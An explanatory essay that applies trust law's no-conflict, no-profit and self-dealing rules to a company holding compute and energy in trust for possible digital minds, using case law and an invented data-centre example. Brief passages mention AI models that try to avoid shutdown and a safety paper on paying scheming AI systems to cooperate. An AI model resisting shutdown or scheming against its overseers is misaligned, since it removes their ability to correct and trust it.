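# Conflict-of-interest rules for trustees who compete with digital minds for compute and energy

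## What would it mean for humans to hold compute and energy in trust for digital minds?

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person, the trustee, owns property but must use it for the benefit of another. Trusts come from English law and are common in countries that inherited it, such as the United States, Canada and Australia. Trustees control the property as an owner would and could easily use it for themselves, so courts hold them to strict rules on conflicts of interest. Broadly, trustees may not profit from the property or bargain over it on their own behalf. Judges developed these rules in disputes over leases, family estates and company shares.

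The rules may also bear on how humans hold resources for digital minds. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that computer systems could come to matter morally for their own sake. Such systems would need compute (the chips and data centres that do the processing) and energy to run it. If humans reserved some of each for these systems before the systems could manage it themselves, humans would in effect hold that share on their behalf while wanting the same chips and electricity for human purposes. No legal system now recognises a trust of this kind, so what trust law would require of the people who held the share has to be worked out by analogy with an ordinary trust.

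### How a trust works

Suppose a woman transfers a rented house to her brother, who must hold it for her six-year-old granddaughter. The woman is the settlor, the person who creates the trust. Her brother is the trustee and has legal title, which means his name is on the land register, he signs the leases and collects the rent, and a bank or a tenant can deal with him as the owner. The granddaughter is the beneficiary. She has the beneficial interest, a right to benefit from the house and its rent, which a court will enforce against the trustee. If the trustee goes bankrupt, his creditors cannot take the house to pay his private debts.

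The settlor, beneficiary and trustee of a trust all give something up. *Re-imagining the Express Trust* (2024), a Cambridge lecture on trusts that people set up deliberately, points out that the settlor can no longer control the property once the trust exists, and that the beneficiary can enjoy it only on the trust's terms. The trustee usually has wide discretion to respond to changing circumstances, but is also bound by those terms.

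Lawyers call the brother a fiduciary, a word that *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) traces to *fiducia*, the Latin for trust. A fiduciary must act loyally for another person in some matter. Company directors and solicitors are fiduciaries too, but the trustee is the standard case. The brother makes the decisions and knows the state of the house and the local rents, while the granddaughter depends on choices that she cannot check. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (2023) works with two legal duties of a fiduciary, care and loyalty. The brother must manage the house well under the duty of care, and the conflict rules are part of his duty of loyalty, which requires him to manage it for the granddaughter.

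If the brother wants to live in the house himself, he becomes a rival claimant, a trustee who wants the trust's resource for himself or for people he serves. Only the six-year-old would have a reason to object when he chose himself as tenant and set his own rent.

A trustee could hold compute and energy in much the same way as a house. Trustees can hold most things that a person can own, and Mondaq's *Approaching Digital Assets as a Professional Trustee* describes the duties of professional trustees as largely the same whatever the asset. In practice, a trustee would hold servers, a lease of space in a data centre, or a contract for the supply of power. Making a digital mind the beneficiary is harder, because an AI system today is legally closer to trust property than to a beneficiary. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that current law generally treats AI systems as tools,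 products or services, and not as legal persons that can own or transfer assets.

### How likely digital minds are

A digital mind here means an AI system that matters morally for its own sake. Whether any exist is disputed. The fullest record of expert opinion is Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people who worked on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 academics from philosophy, cognitive science and other fields, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

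The survey defined digital minds somewhat differently, as computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience, including brain simulations. This definition excluded systems that might matter morally only for some other reason. Participants were also asked to consider only systems whose capacity for welfare (for faring well or badly) is at least roughly that of a typical human. The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimate of the chance that this would have happened was 4.5% for 2025 and 20% for 2030, rising to 40% for 2040, 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100.

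Caviola and Saad advise caution about these numbers because they recruited largely through digital-minds research groups and AI safety and policy organisations, and so probably overrepresented people who find the subject important. The differences between groups are another reason for caution. For 2040 the median was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI research and policy experts, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters, though seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion.

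The share held in trust might wait for decades with nobody to use it, or it might already have a claimant whom nobody can identify. Trust law already deals with both situations to some extent. A settlor can provide for grandchildren who are not yet born, and *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (Crawford, 2026) discusses American trusts whose settlors and trustees must now consider that the law may treat embryos as beneficiaries. Doubt about the beneficiary does not remove the temptation to use the property and may well increase it, because a trustee who suspects that the beneficiary will never exist can tell itself that borrowing from the share hurts no one.

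### Why their claims could be large

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) presents the main argument that digital minds would be owed a great deal. The argument centers on the "super-beneficiary", a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can. The paper lists nine ways a digital mind might become one, and three of them bear directly on compute and energy.

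Digital minds might need much less energy to live than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy which sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life, which would be a strong reason to favour the digital minds if energy were scarce. The ratio is illustrative, and nobody has measured it. With enough hardware, a digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human, and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Over much of the range, the compute it needed would rise roughly in line with its speed. Compute would then matter more to a digital mind than wealth does to a human beneficiary, because the amount of life it had would depend on how much compute it got. Digital minds could also be copied as fast as hardware became available, so a small population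 with modest claims could soon become an enormous one.

The argument is hard to avoid even for readers who reject utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income. If fast-multiplying digital minds have as good a claim to it as humans, an equal payment to everyone would fall below what a human needs to live on. A payment meant to benefit everyone equally would go mostly to digital minds, since the money that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year.

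One reply is that a community may favour its own members, as states favour their citizens over needier foreigners. Another is that shares should reflect bargaining power, which for now lies with humans. Shulman and Bostrom accept that one could hold such views, but warn that people have used similar reasoning to excuse the oppression of other humans and the abuse of animals. In the survey, most participants doubted that minds with over a thousand times the human capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. This doubt does not undermine the argument from numbers, because the survey's median estimate was that digital minds could together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, assuming the first is a machine-learning system built by 2040.

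Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and super-beneficiaries: humans take everything, super-beneficiaries take everything, or super-beneficiaries take 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total well-being would find the third option about 99.99% as good as the second. An ordinary human might find it over 90% as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world so rich that 0.01% of the total would far exceed everything humans own today. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) repeat the comparison and also suggest that there is a plausible case for several minimums, one of which is a much larger human share of around 10% of accessible resources.

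The compromise depends on that future wealth. Until then there is no astronomical surplus to divide, and if a data centre has 100 megawatts (MW) of power, whatever one side uses is unavailable to the other. A trustee can't use either percentage to decide how large the share should be now. Trust law doesn't settle this either, because it takes the size of the trust property as given and governs how the trustee behaves with it. The case for a trust therefore needs only the premise that digital minds would be owed something, which is much weaker than Shulman and Bostrom's premise.

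### Where a trust fits among policies for digital minds

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argued instead that humans have reason not to create beings whose claims would override their own. The essay *Three kinds of digital minds governance* uses the term preventive governance for policies like this, which aim to stop digital minds from coming into existence. Protective governance would accept that they may exist and guard them against mistreatment, narrowly defined as active damage to basic interests such as avoiding pointless suffering. Integrative governance would bring them into society, perhaps with rights to make contracts, own property or vote.

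A trust of compute and energy falls between protection and integration. It goes beyond protecting digital minds from abuse by reserving resources for them, but humans still control those resources. If prevention succeeded completely, the share would have no beneficiary, and somebody would have to decide where it went. According to the essay, once protections depend on certain signs of a mind, AI systems have an incentive to fake or acquire those signs, and more systems could qualify than anyone could provide for. A trust would have the same problem, since each new beneficiary of a fixed share would leave less for the others.

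Bostrom and Shulman offer a reason for holding resources over time instead of handing them out at once. They suggest that society may owe early AI systems compensation, either for the restrictions that public safety required or for the benefits that the systems conferred, and that developers could preserve copies of those systems so that they can receive it later, when strict safety measures are no longer necessary. Somebody would have to look after the compensation in the meantime. (They also caution that a digital mind's consent protects it poorly if its makers engineered the consent.)

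### Why the holder would want the share

The organisations best able to hold compute and energy are those that already run data centres, and they run them because they have customers for the output. Participants in the Caviola and Saad survey expected companies to lead the production of digital minds in the first decade, ahead of governments and universities. A company that built digital minds would often be the natural candidate to hold their share, but it would also have a profitable use of its own for all of it.

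*Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, an essay that compares developers' duties to those of parents, argues that developers probably won't meet these duties unprompted. Companies will tend to design their services for profit, whatever the effect on the welfare of the digital minds that provide them, and competition will wear down protections that cost money. Even a conscientious trustee would face this competition. If one operator holds a fifth of its capacity in trust for digital minds and its rival does not, the rival can serve more customers or charge them less.

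The law firm Akerman has warned chief executives that if people come to see AI as a moral patient (a being whose welfare counts) rather than as software, trillions of dollars of AI assets and infrastructure could become unusable. The figure is part of a warning to business, not a measurement, but it shows that a commercial adviser sees claims on behalf of AI systems as a threat to the value of the hardware. Technical progress may not relieve the scarcity soon. One consideration that Caviola and Saad collected is that, even after AI matches humans at most economically valuable work, it will take time to harness enough energy for everything people want to do.

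Survey participants broadly expected the public to underestimate how much welfare digital minds are capable of. If they are right, a trustee that used up the compute and energy it held for digital minds might also face little public complaint.

### What lawyers and AI researchers have written so far

Most legal writing on loyalty and AI is about duties owed to humans. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* is a guide to building AI systems for operators who owe duties to their clients, and *Fiduciary Principles in AI* argues that AI systems should be loyal to their users. In *AI and trusteeship*, Brown concludes that an AI system could not be a trustee because the office depends so much on discretion and judgment.

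A few works come closer to humans holding property for AI. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) contrasts an AI system's owner with its guardian, who manages its affairs as a steward, and notes that guardianship breaks down if the guardian disappears. Moosbrugger and colleagues propose an "AI Development Trust" through which AI systems would hold beneficial interests under existing law and trustees would have fiduciary duties. Crawford observes in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026) that the law already allows trusts for animals and most likely allows them for the upkeep of AI companions. She argues that such trusts concentrate discretion in the trustee, and calls for stricter fiduciary duties, more oversight, time limits and caps on the resources the trusts tie up.

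The most concrete plan comes from an AI safety paper. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers paying AI systems that have goals of their own to cooperate with humans. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI systems' interests and could later spend it on computing power for them. The AI systems would then have to trust the foundation instead of the AI company, which has an obvious motive to keep the money. To keep the trustees loyal, the researchers would bind them legally as far as possible, which they fear is not far, and choose people who care about the task.

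No published work appears to apply trust law's conflict rules to people who hold resources for AI systems while wanting those resources themselves. This may be because some lawyers would prefer to do without a trustee. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs, because humans and AI systems that can trade have less reason to fight. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* cautions that AI systems with a right to sue might not believe that human courts would rule against humans on their behalf. Even if the law granted all these rights, a digital mind that did not yet exist, or could not yet run its own affairs, would still need somebody to hold its share.

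### An example: the Operator

An invented case makes the rules easier to test. Every figure in it is an assumption.

In this example, a company, the Operator, runs a data centre with 100 MW of power. It holds 20 MW of this, the share, as interim trustee, which means it keeps the share until digital minds can govern it themselves. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the share comes to 175,200 megawatt-hours (MWh). The example leaves open whether any digital mind exists yet.

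For one year the Operator uses 5 MW of the share, or 43,800 MWh, to serve its own customers. The market rent for that capacity is $50 million, or about $1,140 per MWh. This is far more than electricity alone would normally cost, so the rent is best understood as the price of working compute with its power supply. The customers pay the Operator $80 million, and serving them costs it $15 million before rent. The Operator pays the share the full market rent in version A and $30 million in version B.

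| Assumed figures for one year | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the Operator's customers | $80 million | $80 million |
| The Operator's own costs | $15 million | $15 million |
| Rent that the Operator pays to the share | $50 million | $30 million |
| What the Operator keeps | $15 million | $35 million |
| Shortfall against market rent | none | $20 million |

In version B the share is $20 million worse off. In version A it receives as much as an outside tenant would have paid, but the Operator still earns $15 million that year from property it holds for someone else.

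## What do the no-conflict and no-profit rules forbid?

Whether the Operator could keep its $15 million in version A depends on two rules of trust law. The no-conflict rule forbids a fiduciary to act where its own interest, or a duty to someone else, may conflict with its duty as a fiduciary. The no-profit rule forbids it to keep an unauthorised gain made through its position. Both rules bind only fiduciaries, so they might not bind a company that has power over digital minds or has promised them something.

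### Who owes a duty of loyalty

The leading recent authority on who counts as a fiduciary is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025). Three customers bought cars on credit through dealers who arranged the loans. The lenders paid the dealers commissions that the customers knew little or nothing about. The customers argued that the dealers owed them a duty of loyalty, which made the commissions secret profits.

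The court disagreed. It held that a person becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to manage someone else's property or affairs exclusively on that person's behalf, in circumstances where he knows or ought to know that this means putting his own interests aside. The dealers had given no such undertaking, since everyone involved was plainly pursuing their own interests. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, offering to find the best deal does not amount to offering to act altruistically.

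The court also held that power over a dependent person does not by itself create the duty. On this reasoning, a developer would not become its models' fiduciary just because it can copy, alter or switch them off. But an undertaking does not require a contract, and a person can give one without thinking about loyalty. Someone who takes charge of property for others without being appointed has a trustee's duties. One of the court's examples was a man who managed land as the self-appointed agent of a landowner's unidentified heirs. A company holding compute for digital minds that nobody can yet identify is in a similar position, except that the law already recognised the heirs as persons.

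The rules are easy to apply to the Operator by analogy, because it accepted the office of trustee, but harder to apply to a developer that has made a public promise. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record their preferences. Anthropic's update on Claude Opus 3 describes that model, retired on 5 January 2026, as the first to go through the full process. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

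Even so, the promise probably falls short of an undertaking of loyalty. Anthropic's stated reasons for it were the safety risks of models that try to avoid shutdown, some users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research and, "most speculatively", the models' own welfare. A company that acts partly for its users and its own research has not agreed to act only for its models. Anthropic also said that it does not currently commit to acting on the preferences it records, and that it retires models because keeping them available costs too much. A fiduciary could not weigh its own costs against the beneficiary's interests in this way. Finally, the weights belong to Anthropic, whereas a fiduciary manages someone else's property or affairs. One could reply that a model's survival is its own affair, but the other difficulties would remain.

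Anthropic's own labels do not settle the question, because the test is objective. It calls another of its commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a "voluntary safety policy", but a court could still ask what a reasonable onlooker would take such a promise to mean. Anthropic also says it is exploring ways to give past models concrete means of pursuing their interests. If it set aside compute for this purpose, announced that it would not use that compute itself and began managing it on the models' behalf, it would look much more like a self-appointed trustee. The blog Meditations on Digital Minds says the existing promise is a good precedent but probably does not benefit models much directly.

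Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, takes a broader view of undertakings. He argues that a developer gives one through its product's design, because an AI assistant built for advice or companionship presents itself as acting for the user and invites reliance. This is hard to reconcile with *Hopcraft*, since a dealer who offers to find a suitable loan also invites reliance. The duties Lange describes are owed to users, not to AI systems. If he is right, a developer that held a share for digital minds would owe loyalty to two groups that want the same compute.

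### What the rules say and how strict they are

Lawyers usually quote both rules from Lord Herschell's judgment in *Bray v Ford* (1896), which concerned a solicitor who was a governor of a charitable college and charged it a profit on his legal work. Lord Herschell called it an "inflexible rule" that a fiduciary may not make a profit, unless the terms of the position expressly allow it, and may not put himself where his interest and duty conflict. He based the rule on a practical concern rather than on morality. Human nature being what it is, a fiduciary with something to gain may let interest sway him and so harm the people he should protect. The rule therefore binds honest trustees as well as dishonest ones, and a beneficiary does not have to prove that the trustee gave in to temptation. Courts still rely on the passage, and an Irish Court of Appeal judgment listed on vLex quoted it in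 July 2024.

Judges and scholars disagree about how likely a conflict has to be. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), Lord Upjohn asked whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would see a "real sensible possibility of conflict", which excludes far-fetched chains of events. He had similarly required a real conflict, not a theoretical one, in *Boulting v Association of Cinematograph, Television and Allied Technicians* (1963). But he was dissenting in *Boardman*, and the majority made the fiduciaries account for their profit. Others read the older cases as ruling out any possibility of conflict, and McClean's *The Theoretical Basis of the Trustee's Duty of Loyalty* suggests that Canadian courts have not been strict enough.

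The Operator would fail either test, because it wants the share's capacity now. The choice of test would matter more for a trustee with capacity to spare, such as a university that holds 20 MW for digital minds and has another 30 MW of its own idle. On the strictest reading, the university is already in conflict because it might run short one day. On Lord Upjohn's test, the answer depends on whether a reasonable person would expect a shortage while the university is still trustee. If it plans to double its computing within three years, they probably would.

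The relationship between the two rules is also disputed. Lord Upjohn treated the no-profit rule as part of the wider no-conflict rule. In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), a UK Supreme Court case about the no-profit rule, Lord Briggs said, as quoted by LawTeacher, that the duty to account for profits exists in its own right and does not depend on a breach of some other duty.

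This could matter for hours that would otherwise go unused. Suppose that for 1,000 hours no digital mind can use the share, and its power contract allows only the Operator to use the capacity instead. The Operator runs its customers' work on those 20,000 MWh. At the rates in the invented example, it would make about $30 million after its own costs and before any rent. The share has lost nothing, and the Operator could argue that its interest never conflicted with its duty because there was no better use of the hours for the share. If the no-profit rule applies independently of the no-conflict rule, the Operator would still have to account for the gain.

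A trustee may do what either rule forbids if the terms of the trust authorise it or the beneficiary gives fully informed consent. The UK Supreme Court noted in *Hopcraft* that a trustee has no right to be paid for its work without authorisation, so the Operator could not charge the share a management fee unless the terms allowed one.

### Conflicts between two duties

The Operator's main conflict is between interest and duty, because it makes money when its customers get compute that could have gone to digital minds. It owes those customers the service they paid for, but this is an ordinary contractual duty, not a duty of loyalty.

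A trustee with nothing to gain can also have a conflict. A charity might hold one block of compute for medical researchers and another for digital minds, and earn nothing from either. If a supplier offers it one extra block, giving that block to one group means the other goes without. The UK Supreme Court said in *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014) that a fiduciary who acts for two principals with potentially conflicting interests needs the informed consent of both. The same problem would arise if the Operator's chief executive held the share personally, since she would owe loyalty to the company as its director and to digital minds as their trustee. If the trustee gains nothing in such cases, only the no-conflict rule applies.

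The law is more relaxed when the competing beneficiaries belong to a single trust. According to *Hopcraft*, a trustee who chooses between them fulfils its duty of loyalty to each by being completely impartial and having no interest of its own. So how the share is set up could make a large difference. If the researchers and the digital minds were beneficiaries of one trust, the charity could divide the extra block by impartial judgment. If it held two separate trusts, impartiality would not be enough without authorisation or consent on both sides.

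### *Keech v Sandford* and the refused grid connection

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), the best-known case on the no-profit rule, a trustee took something that the beneficiary could not have had. A man left his estate, including a lease of the profits of Romford market, near London, to a trustee for a child. Before the lease ran out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child's benefit, but the landlord refused. A landlord could normally seize a tenant's goods if the rent went unpaid, but this lease covered only the market's takings, so there was nothing to seize. The landlord would have had to rely on the tenant's promise to pay, and a child could not make a binding promise. The trustee then took a new lease for himself, and the child sued.

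Both sides agreed that a trustee who renews a lease normally does so for the beneficiary. The trustee argued that he had clear proof that the landlord had refused to renew for the child. The Lord Chancellor, Lord King, accepted the proof and did not accuse him of fraud, but still ruled for the child. He acknowledged that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease. But he thought that few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries if trustees could take them for themselves whenever a landlord refused the beneficiary, and that the trustee should have let the lease run out instead. Lord King ordered him to assign the lease to the child and account for the profits since the renewal, but protected him against liability for the promises he had made to the landlord.

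Lord King's predecessor, Lord Macclesfield, had let fiduciaries invest trust money for themselves and keep the profit as long as they repaid what they took. He was convicted in 1725 of taking bribes and losing clients' money through speculation, which may help explain why the court then became so strict.

Suppose the share needs another 10 MW, and the Operator applies to the local utility for a connection on the share's behalf. The utility refuses because it could not hold digital minds to a contract or sue them for unpaid bills, but it offers the same connection to the Operator for the Operator's own use. The utility's reason is close to the landlord's in *Keech*, and by analogy the Operator could not keep the connection for itself. It could decline the offer, or accept it and hold the connection for the share. If it accepted, the share would cover the charges the Operator had promised to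 pay, and any profit from the connection would belong to the share. The utility's preference would not change this, because the utility cannot release a trustee from a duty owed to someone else.

The rule makes sense here because the Operator writes the application and handles the negotiations. It could apply half-heartedly, or tell the utility that the Operator itself would be an easier customer, and nobody could prove it had done so.

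One objection is that the connection may go to a third company, leaving both the share and the Operator worse off. Lord King accepted that kind of loss when he said the trustee should have let the lease expire. The Operator could avoid the loss by taking the connection for the share, but it has little incentive to take on the work and financial risk for a gain it cannot keep.

*Keech* also differs from this example because the child already had a lease, whereas the share would be getting something new. The closest match would be the renewal of the share's existing power contract. Later courts have applied the no-profit rule to new opportunities too. In the House of Lords' *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942), directors who had bought shares for themselves and sold them at a large profit had to pay that profit to their company, even though the company could not have bought the shares itself.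 They were liable because the opportunity had come to them through their position. An Operator that had applied for its own connection before it became trustee would have a better argument for keeping it.

### Where the Operator's interest would pull against its duty

In an ordinary week, the conflict might arise over how to divide power during a shortage. Suppose a fault reduces the site from 100 MW to 70 MW for a day. A proportional cut would leave the share with 14 MW and the Operator with 56 MW. Even though this seems fair, the no-conflict rule applies if the Operator chooses the formula on the day, because it has a stake in the decision. The no-profit rule would cover whatever the Operator earned from hours that belonged to the share. If the trust's terms set the formula beforehand, the Operator would not have to make that decision.

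The Operator would then have to divide the 14 MW among the digital minds. Neither rule applies to that decision as long as the Operator has no stake in which minds get the power, but other duties do. Pollard argues in *The Short-form 'Best Interests Duty'* that trustees must use their powers for a proper purpose and act fairly, though not necessarily equally, between groups of beneficiaries. He criticises the common instruction to act in the beneficiaries' best interests, partly because it gives little help when a decision affects beneficiaries differently. The no-conflict rule would apply again if some of the minds worked for the Operator's customers, because the Operator would then profit from keeping those minds running.

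Both rules apply when the Operator sets the rent. The Operator is on both sides of the bargain, wanting a high rent as trustee and a low one as tenant. Even when it pays the full market rent, as in version A, it has decided for itself what that rent is and kept a profit. If it rented the capacity to an unconnected company and bargained badly, neither rule would apply, and the complaint would be that it had managed the share carelessly.

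Buying new capacity raises the problem in *Regal* again. If a supplier has only enough chips this year for one more 10 MW block, and the Operator learns of them while buying for the share, the Operator could not take them for itself and keep the profit. It might instead decide that the share should save its money, and buy none of these chips for itself either. A decision not to buy is normally a question of prudence, outside both rules, but this one could involve a conflict because the Operator also buys chips on its own account and may pay less for them if the share stays out of the market.

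The trustee of an ordinary family trust does not decide how many grandchildren are born, but the Operator might decide how many new minds are created. It could benefit from having either fewer minds or more. Fewer minds would leave more of the share idle and available for the Operator to borrow, while more minds could work for its customers with their energy charged to the share. If the trust lets the Operator admit new beneficiaries, the no-conflict rule applies to how it uses that power, and the no-profit rule applies to what it gains by charging its workers' energy to the share.

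Neither rule determines how many minds there should be. If minds divide 20,000 kilowatts equally, each has 200 kilowatts when there are 100 minds and 50 when there are 400. The original minds lose three-quarters of their power even if the trustee gains nothing. A duty to be impartial between beneficiaries does not help much either, because it leaves open whether minds that do not yet exist count as beneficiaries. Whoever sets up the share would need to decide this in its terms.

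The Operator would also have an interest in prolonging its trusteeship. A trust for a child can end on a particular birthday, but there is no agreed test for when digital minds can govern their own resources. If the Operator judges their readiness, each year it finds them unready gives it another year of control over the share, along with any fee the terms allow. It could set the standard too high even while acting in good faith. It might also be tempted to hand over early, to minds that could not yet bargain well, and then rent the capacity back cheaply. The no-conflict rule applies in both cases and is a strong reason to give the decision to someone else.

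That person would still need a standard for readiness, which the conflict rules do not provide. The rules also barely cover a trustee that gains nothing and delays only because it fears what independent digital minds might do to humans. If the trustee also owes humans a duty of loyalty, it has a conflict between two duties. If it does not, it is better to ask, as Pollard does, whether the power to delay was meant to protect digital minds or to protect people from them.

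## Why can a trustee's purchase of trust property be undone even when the price was fair?

In version A of the invented example, the Operator leased 5 MW of the share for a year, paid the full market rent of $50 million and kept $15 million of what its customers paid. The no-profit rule applies to that $15 million. Under the self-dealing rule, a beneficiary can also have the lease itself undone without arguing that the rent was too low.

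### The rule in England and America

Lawyers usually take the rule from the English case *Tito v Waddell (No 2)* (1977), in which Sir Robert Megarry described a trustee's purchase of trust property from himself as "voidable by any beneficiary ex debito justitiae, however fair the transaction". A voidable sale is valid until someone entitled to do so has it set aside. "Ex debito justitiae" means that a beneficiary can have this done as of right, so the court does not consider whether the sale did any harm. *A Re-Appraisal of the Fiduciary Self-Dealing and Fair-Dealing Rules* (Conaglen, 2006) notes that Megarry distinguished this from the fair-dealing rule, which applies when a trustee buys a beneficiary's own interest from that beneficiary. There the trustee at least has to bargain with someone else, whereas a trustee who buys from the trust is both buyer and seller.

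The English rule also stops trustees from selling their own property to the trust or dealing with the trust in any other personal capacity, according to *Trustee self-dealing in the light of the E&F Settlements cases*, a guide by the law firm Macfarlanes. A trustee can break the rule even if he loses money. If the Operator's customers had paid only $60 million, the Operator would have lost $5 million after its own costs and the rent, and the lease could still be challenged.

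The rule is in section 802 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute from 2000 that most American states have enacted in some version. Oregon's version, in the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Duty of loyalty* (2011), covers any "sale, encumbrance or other transaction" involving the investment or management of trust property that a trustee enters into for its own account. An affected beneficiary can have the transaction set aside. The wording is broad enough to cover a lease, so a beneficiary could challenge a year's use of the share's capacity without arguing that it was really a purchase.

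The code's official comment adds that it makes no difference whether the trustee acted in good faith or paid a fair price. American lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule. Once a beneficiary shows that the trustee dealt with trust property on its own account, the court does not go on to ask whether the deal was a good one. By analogy, version A is as voidable as version B, in which the Operator paid $20 million too little. The $20 million would affect how much money the share could recover, but not whether the lease could stand. (Undoing a lease of electricity that customers have already used is a separate difficulty.)

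The Operator could not avoid the conflict rule by leasing the capacity to a subsidiary, because Oregon's statute presumes a conflict when a trustee deals with a company in which the trustee has an interest that might affect its judgment.

Both countries allow exceptions. Under Oregon's statute, a deal stands if the trust's terms authorise it, a court approves it, the beneficiary consents or waits too long to sue, or the contract or claim dates from before the trusteeship. A trustee bank may also take deposits of trust money if this is fair to the beneficiaries. The court can appoint a special fiduciary to decide on a conflicted deal in the trustee's place. This would suit the Operator well, because an outsider could then decide whether to rent it the 5 MW and for how much.

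English-law trustees have recently obtained broader permission. In two connected cases in 2020, the Royal Court of Jersey gave the trustees of a group of trusts a general power to self-deal in future, provided they obtained professional advice each time that the terms were at least as good for the beneficiaries as those of a deal between strangers. A similar power would protect version A from being undone but leave version B voidable. However, the main beneficiaries and the protector, who could appoint and remove the trustees, had supported the application. Macfarlanes warns that a court may be less lenient without that support, and digital minds that do not yet exist could not give it.

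### Lord Eldon's hidden coal mine

The classic reason for undoing a fair sale comes from *Ex parte Lacey* (1802), in which a man responsible for selling a bankrupt's property bought part of it himself at auction. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, thought that in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred a court could not find out whether such a buyer had cheated.

Lord Eldon imagined a trustee who discovers, through managing an estate, a valuable coal mine under it. The trustee keeps this to himself and agrees to buy the estate. The price may look fair to everyone else because nobody else knows about the coal. If the trustee later denies that he knew about it, the court has no evidence to disprove his denial. Lord Eldon therefore let the beneficiaries take the property back if they wished, whether or not the trustee had gained an advantage.

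The Operator's equivalent of the coal mine would be knowledge of future demand. Suppose that when it fixes the rent, any broker would confirm $50 million as the market rate, but the Operator knows from negotiations with a large customer that the same capacity will fetch $70 million within weeks. The share loses $20 million, as in version B, even though the paperwork looks the same as in version A.

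The English Court of Appeal was less strict in *Holder v Holder* (1968). The defendant was an executor, whose duties are much like a trustee's. He tried to give up the office, but his renunciation was legally ineffective. He later bought a farm from the estate at auction, and others with an interest in the estate sued to set the sale aside. The court let the sale stand. Lord Justice Harman reasoned that the defendant had not really been on both sides of it, because he had not helped to instruct the valuer, had never taken up an executor's duties and had gained no special knowledge as executor.

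Lord Justice Danckwerts rejected Lord Eldon's reasoning. He said judges find out what people knew and intended almost every day, and recalled an earlier judge's remark that what a man has in mind is a fact, just as the condition of his digestion is.

That is a good answer for cases that reach trial, but a beneficiary who has never heard of the coal has no reason to sue. Under the strict rule, she needs to know only that her trustee bought the land. The rule is therefore useful even if judges are as good at finding facts as Danckwerts thought. *Holder* would help the Operator very little, because the Operator manages the share, sets the rent and has the inside knowledge that the executor lacked.

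### Edelman's argument that there is no single rule

In his lecture *Understanding the "Self Dealing" Rule in Equity*, Edelman (2013), then a judge in Western Australia, argued that lawyers use the name "self-dealing rule" for several different rules. He starts from the rule that a contract needs two parties, so a trustee who already owns land in law can't sell it to himself. The supposed sale is void, meaning that it never had any legal effect. It is a mistake to call it voidable, because there is no sale for a beneficiary to set aside.

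The same applies to leases. In *Rye v Rye* (1962), two men who owned land together had supposedly let it to themselves, and the House of Lords refused to read a statute on conveyances as allowing this. Lord Denning questioned whether the law should recognise a notice to quit that a man gives himself. On this view, *Holder* is hard to justify as a sale, because the executor already had legal title to the farm. Edelman suggests it might make sense as an agreement in which the executor paid to be released from his duties over the land.

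Edelman treats the other situations separately. If the trustee sells to someone who will hold the property for him, the result depends on whether he had authority to sell and what the buyer knew. If a beneficiary agrees to give up her interest to the trustee, the contract can be valid because there are two parties, subject to the rules on informed consent. The case of a director who takes company property also differs, because the company is a separate legal person and owned the property before he did. If he took it without authority, he holds it on trust for the company.

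If the Operator signed for both sides in version A, on Edelman's analysis there was never a lease. The Operator simply used 43,800 MWh of the share's energy and moved $50 million between two of its own accounts. If its subsidiary signed as tenant, the lease would be a real contract between two companies, and the dispute would be about whether the trust's terms allowed it.

This matters most where nobody can yet sue for the beneficiaries. A voidable lease stands until someone attacks it, so the Operator could rely on it for years. A void lease gives the Operator no rights, and a later trustee could ignore it. But the older view has an advantage for the share, because only the beneficiary can undo a voidable deal and the trustee remains bound by it. If market rent fell to $30 million halfway through a long lease, the share could hold the Operator to the $50 million it had promised. On Edelman's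 view there would be no promise to enforce, though the share might still have a claim for breach of trust.

He acknowledges that his view is not the accepted one. The High Court of Australia repeated Megarry's version of the rule in *Clay v Clay* (2001), and Oregon's statute uses the word "voidable".

### What compute logs could prove

Unlike an estate owner in 1802, who had no meter for coal, a data centre can record how much power each rack of servers draws, which chips are busy and whose work they are running. If a court could read these records years later, Lord Eldon's worry that the facts could not be discovered might seem out of date.

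Logs would help a lot with some kinds of misuse. If the Operator told the court that it had borrowed 5 MW when it had taken 8 MW, a reliable log would show the difference. It would also show whether the Operator took the hours when compute was most valuable and left the share with the rest. The Operator would have to be prevented from altering the logs, probably by sending the readings to someone outside the company as they are made.

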